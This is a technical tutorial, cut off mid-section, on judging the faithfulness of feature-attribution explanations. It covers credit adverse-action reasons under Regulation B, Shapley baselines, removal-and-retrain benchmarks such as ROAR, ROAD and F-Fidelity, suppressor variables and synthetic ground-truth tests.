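The duty to give principal reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes an official interpretation. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* sets these conditions:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
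- If the denial came from a scoring system, the notice may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.
- The lender may choose the number of reasons, although more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

According to the Federal Reserve, a lender that complies with the commentary in good faith has legal protection under the Act. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew its guidance on notices for decisions made by complex algorithms, and in 2026 it removed a test for discriminatory effects from Regulation B. Shanklin and colleagues note that neither step changed the requirements above.

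The first two conditions require faithfulness, since a plausible reason that the model did not use would violate them, but they do not prescribe a metric. The CFPB gives two examples of acceptable methods. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce results substantially similar to either of these.

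Both examples assume that each factor has its own score, as on a traditional scorecard where the points add up. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out that finding reasons is straightforward for such models but becomes difficult when factors interact. Their procedure, which their employer Wells Fargo later applied to patent, groups related features into factors and calculates each factor's Shapley value for the difference in model score between the applicant and an approved baseline profile. The factors with the largest values become the reasons. On an additive scorecard, each Shapley value is the applicant's shortfall in points, so the procedure agrees with the CFPB's examples if the comparison group is the same.

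### Which applicant to compare with

The choice of baseline can change the reasons even on a simple scorecard. In this invented example, an applicant needs at least 40 points to pass, and points depend only on the length of the credit history and utilisation (the share of a credit limit that the applicant is using).

| | Credit history | Utilisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | 10 | 15 | 25 |
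| Applicant just above the line | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Strong applicant | 40 | 35 | 75 |

The rejected applicant scores 30 points below the strong applicant on credit history and 20 below on utilisation, so this comparison makes credit history the first reason. The shortfalls are only 2 and 15 against the applicant just above the passing score, which makes utilisation the first reason. The second answer is more useful because someone with almost as short a history got the loan, and raising the utilisation score to 30 would bring the rejected applicant to the passing score.

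Shanklin and colleagues give three reasons for a baseline near the approval line. First, the notice explains why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, so the comparison should involve the standard for approval. Second, one of the CFPB's examples uses applicants near the line. Third, applicants should learn from the notice where they fell short of qualifying, and a comparison with someone far above the line obscures that. For these reasons, the near-line baseline is the better choice, but the law does not require it, since the CFPB also accepts a comparison with all applicants. Nair and colleagues allow for several baselines, including the nearest point on the approval line, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

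*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) instead averages the Shapley values over several real applicants who passed. According to the paper, attributions can add up exactly to the score difference even if the baseline is inappropriate. Grouping features is also a problem, because a large value for revolving credit (mostly credit cards) does not show whether the trouble is high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit, and the notice has to name something the applicant can recognise.

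### Two factors that count only together

Even with a good baseline, one must still choose how to treat interactions between features. Shanklin and colleagues use an example in which the model score is the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. A higher score supports denial. A short credit history and high utilisation raise the score by 4, but only when they occur together. Past missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The applicant has all four problems, so the score is 9.5 above the baseline.

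| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley calculation divides the joint effect of 4 equally between credit history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries instead. Yet improving either credit history or utilisation alone would lower the score by 4, more than improving either factor in the notice. If the high utilisation were an error in the applicant's file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

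The Shapley values have the advantage of not counting the joint effect twice. The falls in the last column do count it twice, so they add up to 13.5 although the score is only 9.5 above the baseline. If "principal reasons" means the factors that account for the largest shares of the difference, the Shapley ranking is appropriate. Regulation B does not require that reading, since a notice need not say how much each factor contributed. It also does not require a lender to rank factors by the effect of improving each one alone.

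That alternative can also fail. Suppose the penalty of 4 applied if either the credit history or the utilisation was poor. Improving only one would leave the penalty in place, so both single-factor effects would be zero, and a notice based on them would omit the largest penalty in the application. The Shapley values would still be 2 and 2, so they don't show whether the applicant needs to fix one factor or both.

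A third candidate measures the two reasons as a pair. Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing the largest Shapley values is equivalent to maximising a version of faithfulness correlation. This version uses the proportion of the notice's factors in each replaced set instead of the summed attributions. With four factors, sets of one or three get twice the weight of sets of two. The table gives this correlation for three possible notices, along with the effects of improving both factors and of having only those two problems.

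| Notice | Weighted correlation | Fall if both factors improve | Rise above baseline from these two problems alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 0.69 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Credit history, utilisation | 0.43 | 4 | 4 |
| Utilisation, delinquency | 0.60 | 7 | 3 |

The Shapley notice has the best correlation, and the two problems it names account on their own for the largest rise. But an applicant who can fix two things should start with utilisation and delinquency. The worst advice for that applicant would be to name the two factors with the largest individual effects, because fixing the second adds nothing once the first is fixed.

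Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. They ask anyone who uses the Shapley ranking to explain why shares of responsibility should decide which reasons appear, and how the resulting notice helps applicants find errors and improve their applications. Preventing discrimination requires the lender to disclose the real grounds for a denial, but all four factors in the example are real grounds, so this purpose does not favor one ranking over another.

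### What to report

A reader can assess such choices only if the evaluator states them. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Its items include the model score, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the perturbations and the uncertainty from sampling. It also covers sanity checks, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the explainer's known weaknesses.

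Their completed one-paragraph example for a credit-risk model uses TreeSHAP, which calculates exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees, to explain the predicted probability of default. The example uses 1,000 training records as the baseline and reports an infidelity of 0.012 under random noise of a stated size. Taking the square root gives a typical error of about 0.11, or 11 percentage points of default probability. Readers cannot tell whether that is better than chance without the result for a control explainer that assigns importance at random.

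The checklist below keeps the items that matter most for a faithfulness score and adds the number of features, a random explainer and a justification. The last column is filled in for the Shapley notice from the previous example, for a lender that wants its notices to tell applicants which improvements would help most.

| Item | What to state | Completed report |
|---|---|---|
| Model score | The output explained, and what a high value means | Log-odds of default for one rejected applicant; higher values support denial |
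| Baseline | The values that replace removed features | An approved applicant just above the line |
| Perturbation | How the inputs change, and the metric | Replace both named factors together, leave the others unchanged, and record the fall in score (comprehensiveness); result 5.5 |
| Number of features | How many change, and whether this is the same for every explanation | Two of four factors, for every notice |
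| Random explainer | The same metric for random choices | Average of 6.1 over all six possible pairs; range 4 to 7 |
| Uncertainty | Sampling error, and variation across inputs or training runs | No sampling error, since the calculation covers every pair; one applicant and one model, so no estimate for others |
| Justification | Why the metric and baseline suit the use | The notice should name the two improvements that lower the score most, and the CFPB's first example also uses applicants near the line |

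The result of 5.5 is more than half of the 9.5 difference, but it is poor because the random explainer, which picks two factors at random, does better on average. Four of the six possible pairs contain exactly one of the interacting factors, and improving that factor removes the whole joint effect. A report on a real system would cover many rejected applicants and give a confidence interval for the average difference from the random explainer.

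A report should state the number of features in an explanation separately, because a metric can give higher scores to explanations padded with irrelevant features. Azzolin and colleagues tested a metric that deletes each link in an explanation with a fixed probability. Explanations containing the top 30% of links scored 18 out of 100, and those containing the top 90% scored 21, although the longer ones included many irrelevant links. When the researchers deleted the same number of links from every explanation, the shorter explanations scored 54 and the longer ones scored 34.

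The lender should write the justification before calculating any scores. The same notice scores 0.69 on the weighted correlation, above the average of 0.56 for random pairs, so a lender that chose the metric afterwards could present a poor notice as a good one. Azzolin and colleagues warn that a bank could tune a metric's settings and keep them secret, so customers would overrate its explanations.

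## Removing features without misleading the model

If an evaluator greys out the pixels that an explanation marks as important, the network receives a picture unlike anything in its training data, which researchers call an out-of-distribution input. The model's score may fall because the grey patches are unfamiliar, even if the missing pixels carried little information. Photographs lack the natural replacements available in some other kinds of data. A lender, for example, can replace a rejected applicant's credit history with an approved applicant's, and the result still looks like an application.

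*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. A network classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of the information, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on damaged photographs.

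Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find a gap in this argument. If a trained model's performance falls when an evaluator replaces some features, the replacement caused the fall. A retrained network may react differently, but that doesn't cast doubt on the cause, because the retrained network is a different model.

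People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, but one objection to removing features is that the model's reaction may depend largely on other factors. Suppose a network learns to label single words as positive or negative, and an evaluator removes a word by replacing it with a placeholder called the MASK token. The training data never contained this token, so the network's score for it depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. Every explanation that removes a word this way uses that score, so two networks could agree on every real word and still get different explanations.

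### Choosing a replacement value

The easiest remedy is to replace the removed pixels with something that disturbs the image less. The average colour produces flat patches with sharp edges. Blurring avoids the edges but leaves some information in coarse shapes and colours. Random noise removes the information but adds its own texture. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) uses a simple inpainting algorithm, which estimates missing pixels from their surroundings.

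For text, Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens (words or pieces of words). They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and took the model's accuracy as a sign of how normal the altered text was for the model. The two best methods were replacing tokens with a placeholder and using an attention mask, which stops the network from reading them. Setting a token's internal representation to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the placeholder did. Cutting tokens out of the text lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than the attention mask did.

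The fifth method samples likely words from a language model and averages the predictions. It was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because sampled words should give the most natural text. One possible reason is that the sampled words add new evidence. If the sampler completes "The film was ___" with "dull", the prediction may change because of that word rather than because the text looks strange, in which case accuracy is a poor measure of how strange the text looks. Sampling is also so slow that Hase and colleagues left it out of their training experiments.

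### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator computes an attribution for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. The evaluator then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images, where lower accuracy means a better explainer.

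This takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 explainers on three collections of photographs and ran a parallel test that kept the top pixels. They made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports a smaller comparison of eight explainers that still needed 120 runs, too many to repeat on ImageNet.

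Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

Retraining similarly changed the results on photographs. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all seemed to work without retraining, but under ROAR they did worse than a random explainer at every removal level. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

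Besides taking computing time, retraining may produce a network that uses different features from the original. Suppose that 50 posts labelled "Atheism" all contain both "Posting" and "Host", that 50 labelled "Christianity" contain neither, and that no other word helps distinguish the two groups. The original classifier uses only "Posting".

| Word deleted everywhere | Accuracy of original classifier | Accuracy after retraining |
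|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| "Posting" | 50% | 100% |
| "Host" | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

When "Posting" is deleted, the retrained classifier switches to "Host" and loses no accuracy. ROAR therefore scores the true explanation, "Posting", the same as the false one, "Host". Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend testing several removal levels, since a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal a group of redundant features. But the drop in the last row does not show which of the two words the original classifier used. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of the dataset's key features than a measurement of one particular model.

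### Hiding the mask

A retrained network can also learn from where features were removed. Suppose each picture is a row of four squares, one white and three black. The class is "left" if the white square is in the left half and "right" otherwise. An explainer correctly identifies the white square, and the evaluator replaces it with a grey or black one.

| Picture | Class | Grey replacement | Black replacement |
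|---|---|---|---|
| W B B B | Left | G B B B | B B B B |
| B W B B | Left | B G B B | B B B B |
| B B W B | Right | B B G B | B B B B |
| B B B W | Right | B B B G | B B B B |

When the patch is filled with grey, a retrained network classifies the pictures by the patch's position and reaches 100% accuracy, the worst possible ROAR result for a correct explanation. When it is filled with black, all four pictures are identical and accuracy drops to 50%.

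Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe the leak with an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here x′ is the altered picture, C is the class and M is the mask, the set of removed positions. I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels, which the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask, and the third is the part of that information that the altered picture conceals. In bits, the grey replacement gives 1 = 0 + 1 − 0 and the black one gives 0 = 0 + 1 − 1.

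The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained networks only on the masks that several explainers produced for the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. The best reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already warned that the positions of missing pixels give a retrained model extra cues.

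ROAD, short for "remove and debias", uses a replacement that is harder to spot. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averaging.

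Rong and colleagues ranked eight explainers by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. When they replaced the removed pixels with a constant colour and retrained the model, the correlation was −0.01. With the neighbour-based replacement, it rose to 0.61.

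The new replacement also made retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 when a constant colour replaced the pixels. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one explainer from 3,903 seconds to 33. But greater consistency does not prove that the rankings are correct. The two removal orders test different claims, and Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement between them may not be desirable.

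The mask's shape still affects the results of both benchmarks. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on photographs of birds with two explainers that did not use the model. Removing half of each picture as scattered random pixels left the retrained model 71% accurate, while removing the same area as one random rectangle left it 28% accurate.

They then applied Gaussian smoothing to the maps from real explainers. Smoothing uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. These counts record only the direction of each change, and some changes were small. Still, a better score under either benchmark may come from a more compact mask. For ROAD, one likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are similar, so averaging can restore scattered pixels but not the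 middle of a large hole.

Song and colleagues also prove that ROAR can give a better score to an explainer that ignores the model. Suppose the label copies the first of two coin tosses. One explainer names whichever toss the model relies on, which is sometimes the second, and another always names the first. Removing the first toss leaves no information about the label, so the explainer that always names that toss gets the better score.

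### Separating the order of removal from the replacement

All these tests require choosing which pixels to remove at each step and what to put in their place. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) separates these choices. Pixel flipping removes pixels in order of importance, and an occlusion strategy is a way of replacing them. An evaluator who varies one choice while holding the other fixed can see which of them changed the ranking.

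Rong and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with three variants that combine results from noisy copies of the image. They removed the most important pixels first and retrained the model. The variant that takes a plain average ranked last of the four when a constant colour replaced the removed pixels and first when values based on neighbouring pixels did, although the explanations were the same in both tests.

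A ranking can also depend on the replacement even when every altered picture looks normal to the model. Suppose a model scores a picture of two squares as (1 − a) + 0.5b, where a and b are the brightness of the first and second squares, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A picture with a black first square and a white second square scores 1.5.

| Replacement | Fall after replacing the first square | Fall after replacing the second square |
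|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.5 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| White | 1 | 0 |

An explainer scores better on the test by ranking the second square first if the replacement colour is black, and by ranking the first square first if it is grey or white. Replacing a black square with black changes nothing, however much the model depends on that square. Retraining would not settle which ranking is right, because the test measures something different about the same model with each replacement.

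### Fine-tuning on random masks

Another remedy is to train the model on inputs with parts missing. For each text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy that kept only a random 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on complete text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. On text with missing tokens, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the replacement methods.

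The training also changed which explainer looked better on sufficiency, where lower scores are better. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME scored 20.0 points and Anchors, which searches for a small set of features that preserves the prediction, scored 11.9. With models trained on gaps, LIME scored 27.1 and Anchors 31.0. The method suits developers who can train a model this way before they deploy it.

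*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a copy of an existing model, training it further on inputs from which a random part has been removed, up to a fraction β (10% by default). These random masks don't depend on any explainer, so the copy cannot learn to infer the class from an explainer's masks, and the same copy can be used to evaluate every explainer.

The evaluation keeps the gaps as small as those in the fine-tuning. If an explanation names s of the input's N features, the number removed at random from those s is

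min(α · s, β · N)

where α is 50% by default. For an input of 100 pixels and an explanation of 10, the evaluator removes 5. For an explanation of 60, half would be 30, but the limit reduces this to 10. The evaluator repeats the draw 50 times and records the average fall in the copy's accuracy, which should be large. A second score removes features from outside the explanation under the same limit, and there the fall should be small.

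To test the metric, Zheng and colleagues needed explainers whose correct order they knew. They took maps from an established explainer and mixed in increasing amounts of random noise, typically 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. More noise should make an explanation worse, so a good metric should rank the maps from least to most noisy. The table gives the rank correlation between that order and the one produced by each metric's total over explanation sizes from 5% to 95%. The signs are set so that 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one. Plain removal deletes all the selected features, while R-Fidelity removes a random part of them, without fine-tuning or the limit β · N.

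| Data and explainer | Features removed | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, SmoothGrad-Squared | Important | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, Grad-CAM | Important | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, LayerCAM | Important | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM | Important | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
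| Activity sensors, Integrated Gradients | Important | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler sensors, Integrated Gradients | Unimportant | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Film reviews, Integrated Gradients | Important | 1.00 | not tested | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yes/no questions, Integrated Gradients | Important | 1.00 | not tested | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity matched or beat the other metrics in every row, but its score of 0.26 for LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, was weak. ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps for CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the reverse order. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to leakage through the masks and possible problems with retraining. R-Fidelity also scored 1.00 in several rows, so partial removal was enough in those cases without fine-tuning.

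The metrics scored equally on text because the text models lost little accuracy when input was removed. Removing a random 10% of the input lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 79.8% for the film-review model, but from 73.2% to 41.8% for the CIFAR-100 network. The fine-tuned copy of that network was still 73.0% accurate after the same removal. Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler metrics for models that are already robust.

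F-Fidelity is faster than ROAR for comparing several explainers. For two explainers on Tiny ImageNet, it took 4,026 seconds, compared with 7,378 for ROAR, and each further explainer adds only its evaluation time. The metric may also help estimate how many features matter. Under idealised assumptions, the fall in accuracy grows until the explanation includes all the most influential features, and eventually shrinks as less influential ones dilute the explanation. Tests on coloured digits of known size roughly followed this pattern.

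The method still scores a copy instead of the original model. Fine-tuning with a larger β makes the copy more robust, but its predictions agree less often with the original's. The limit on removal can also hide effects that appear only when several features are removed together. The noise test shows that a metric can detect damage to one explainer's maps, which is easier than ranking two explainers that are both partly right.

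### Which baselines to run

No single replacement is safe for every model, so an evaluator should run several:

1. Remove a random 5% and 10% of the features and check the model's accuracy. If it barely changes, plain removal from the original model is probably adequate for explanations of that size. If it drops sharply, also score a copy fine-tuned on random masks.
2. Score every explainer with at least three replacements. For images, use the average colour, a blurred copy and ROAD's average of neighbouring pixels. For text, use the placeholder, the attention mask and deletion. For tables, use the comparison that the explanation is meant to make, such as an applicant just above the approval line, together with the average record and a sample of real records.
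3. Keep the explanations, the number of removed features and the order of removal the same for all replacements.
4. For images, include two random explainers, one that removes scattered pixels and one that removes solid blocks. An explainer with compact maps has to beat the blocks, since beating scattered pixels may reflect only the shape of its masks.
5. If the evaluation includes retraining, train another network on the masks alone. If it classifies well, the retrained scores may reflect the masks more than the remaining pixels.

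If the explainers rank in the same order under every replacement, the evaluator can report that order with the range of scores. If the order changes, the evaluator should first check the random explainers. If removing random features lowers the model's score about as much as removing the features the explainers name, the replacement is uninformative, and the evaluator should give the resulting ranking little weight.

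If the remaining replacements involve different comparisons, as the black and white squares do, the evaluator should report the ranking for the comparison that suits the explanation's use, and say that this ranking holds only for that comparison.

In other cases, the replacements are meant to serve the same purpose. The average colour and the average of neighbouring pixels, for example, both represent a missing pixel. If the ranking of two explainers depends on which replacement is used, and neither replacement is clearly more disruptive to the model, the evaluator should report a tie. A majority vote across replacements would not help, because adding two more constant colours to the list could change the winner.

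## Building a test whose right answer is known

When two explainers tie, or their ranking changes with the replacement colour, an evaluator can test them on a case where the correct explanation is known. The answer can come from the process that generated the data, from a model whose weights someone set by hand, or from people who marked the features they thought important. Researchers also use these tests to check metrics, and they build similar tests for a network's internal circuits and for the contributions of images and text.

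Human annotations, such as outlines of objects, are the easiest to obtain because many datasets already contain them, but they test only plausibility. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026) that an expert may accept a false explanation, or reject a correct one because the model found a pattern that nobody has noticed yet.

### Answers taken from the data

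An evaluator who writes the rule that produces the labels knows which features determine them. CLEVR-XAI, which Arras, Osman and Samek published in 2022, does this with questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. An explanation should highlight the objects needed to answer the question. DFKI's catalogue lists two ways of scoring such tests: adding up the importance the explanation assigns to the relevant objects, and checking whether the pixel it ranks as most important lies on one of them.

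FunnyBirds, which Hesse and colleagues published in 2023, used cartoon birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. An evaluator could redraw a bird without its beak instead of greying out a patch, which made the altered pictures more familiar to the model.

*A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, 2025) generates tabular datasets, each with 10,000 rows and 48 features. Each dataset's rows are split into groups, and each group is labeled by a different rule. For example, one rule uses a single feature and another uses the sum of ten squared features. The dataset records which rule and features produced each row's label, so the right answer is known for every row. Moustafa trained a standard model on each of 4,082 such datasets and kept 11, ranging from the worst predicted to the best predicted. An explanation's score combines the share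 of true features it finds, how well it avoids false ones, and how closely its ranking matches the true ranking.

All these tests assume that an accurate model has learned the intended rule. Moustafa's score also gives more weight to harder datasets. If the model predicted those badly, the recorded answer counts most where it is least likely to describe the model. DFKI cites a recommendation to score only inputs that the model classifies correctly and confidently, which reduces this problem but still leaves a small discrepancy. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a network that classified over 99% of its synthetic test images correctly but only approximated the function that determined the labels.

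An image test in *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard a low score can be to interpret. They placed shapes on textured backgrounds and paired every shape with every background equally often, so the background did not help to classify the shape. For a convolutional network, 94% to 96% of the importance fell on the shape. For a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of a picture more freely, it was only 68% to 71%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer used more of the background. The explainers may instead work less well on transformers, and how the pictures were generated does not show which is true.

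### When two features are copies

As with "Posting" and "Host", the data cannot show which of two identical features a model uses. If x₁, x₂ and the target are always equal, a model that outputs x₁, one that outputs x₂ and one that outputs their average all predict the target perfectly.

If the evaluator counts both features as correct because both predict the target, a true explanation of the first model includes only half of the correct features. An explainer that always names both scores perfectly on all three models. Counting only x₁ as correct is no better, because a true explanation of the second model would then score zero.

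The three models give different outputs when the copies have different values. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, they output 1, 0 and 0.5, although such an input never occurs in the data.

### When a feature only cancels noise

A model can also depend on a feature that carries no information about the target. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example in which x₁ is the signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise. The best linear model is x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise and leaves the signal. Here are four equally likely cases:

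| Target | Noise | x₁ (target + noise) | x₂ (noise) | Model output, x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Someone who sees only x₂ can do no better than guess, while someone who sees only x₁ can get 75% right, since x₁ = 0 occurs equally often with both targets. The model uses both features and is always right.

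In the second row, the Shapley values with a baseline of zero are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. They attribute the whole output to x₂, the feature that carries no information about the target. This follows from the definition, because x₁ already equals its baseline and only x₂ differs.

Features like x₂ are called suppressors. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading. Wilming and colleagues analysed a version of the problem in which the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. By their formulas, when the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, the best model has a weight of 0.70 for x₁ and −0.71 for x₂, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude. Plain gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients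 and Shapley values can all assign importance to a suppressor.

Removal tests do the same. Deleting x₂ from the four-case example and retraining lowers the best possible accuracy from 100% to 75%, so an explainer scores higher on ROAR if it names x₂.

### Whether an explanation should report the suppressor

Haufe and colleagues argue that, for most purposes, an explanation should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. If age is not associated with a disease, a high importance score for age would mislead scientists looking for the disease's causes. It could also lead a doctor to reject a good model for relying on an irrelevant feature. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a similar risk for an image classifier when a watermark is unrelated to the class but covers useful pixels. The model may use the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the picture,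 so "correcting" the model to ignore them could make its predictions worse.

The opposing view is that a faithful explanation has to report x₂ because the model uses it. Raising x₂ by 1 while holding x₁ fixed lowers the output by 1, but an explanation that gave x₂ zero importance would predict no change. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention a developer who wants to delete unused inputs and so needs a list of every feature the model uses. If the list omitted x₂, the developer would delete it and break the model.

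If faithfulness means truth about the model, the opposing view is right. Haufe and colleagues' examples show that a faithful explanation can support a false conclusion if the reader takes "the model uses this feature" to mean "this feature is informative about the target". They describe a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be discriminating, or it may be removing the attribute's influence from another feature. In the four cases above, the output is statistically independent of x₂ even though x₂ has a weight of −1. An attribution cannot distinguish discrimination from such a correction without information about how the features are related.

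An explainer designed to satisfy Haufe and colleagues' condition can fail a test of faithfulness. Their Pattern method uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which measures how strongly they vary together. For the four cases, the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so Pattern leaves out the suppressor. But if x₂ is a copy of x₁, Pattern gives both the same importance even if the model uses only x₁. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended Pattern to individual predictions of non-linear models. On a benchmark of synthetic images, the extended method gave importance to fewer uninformative features than its competitors. This shows that it is better at finding informative features, but not that it describes the model more faithfully.

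Test designers should therefore state which of these their test measures. If the correct answer for x₂ is zero, the test measures whether explanations identify informative features, and if the correct answer reflects x₂'s weight in the model, it measures faithfulness.

### Models built for testing

To test faithfulness without guessing what a model learned, researchers can set its weights themselves. XAI-Units, a software package by Lee and colleagues, pairs synthetic datasets with small networks that each have one simple behaviour, much as programmers test one function at a time. The behaviours include:

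- **Weighted sum:** the output adds up the features, each multiplied by a fixed weight.
- **Cancellation:** a yes/no feature wipes out another feature's contribution, as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative.
- **Interaction:** a category determines the weight of another feature, as age group might change how much salary counts towards a credit score.
- **Meaningful zero:** a value of zero changes the output, as a heart rate of 0 would.
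- **AND and OR:** the output follows a logical rule.

Lee and colleagues define a correct attribution for each behaviour and score an explainer by the mean squared difference between its attribution and the correct one. They used ten features per test, plus ten cancelling features in the cancellation test, and averaged the errors over 1,000 inputs and five repetitions. The errors below are for the hand-built networks and are comparable only within a column.

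| Explainer | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Interaction | Meaningful zero | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input × Gradient | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 11.899 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| Shapley sampling | 0 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| LIME, ordinary | 0 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
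| LIME, few features | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.004 | 0.058 | 0.059 |

Input × Gradient multiplies each feature by its gradient, and DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model, while Shapley sampling estimates them by trying random feature orders. Since these last two methods estimate the same quantity, the large gaps between their results must come from estimation error.

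### One test by hand

One pair of features is enough to illustrate the interaction test. Suppose x has a weight of 2 when the category c is 0 and 5 when c is 1. The input is x = 3 and c = 1, so the output is 15. The baseline is x = 0 and c = 0.

Lee and colleagues take the correct attribution for x to be the drop in output when x alone goes to 0, which is 15 − 0 = 15. The correct attribution for c is the further drop when c also goes to 0, which is 0 because the output is already 0.

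The Shapley values are different. Adding x to the baseline first raises the output by 6, and then adding c raises it by another 9. Adding c first changes nothing, and then adding x raises the output by 15. The Shapley values are the averages over these two orders, 10.5 for x and 4.5 for c.

Occlusion gives 15 for x and 9 for c. The last column below gives each attribution's infidelity when the evaluator removes one feature at a time.

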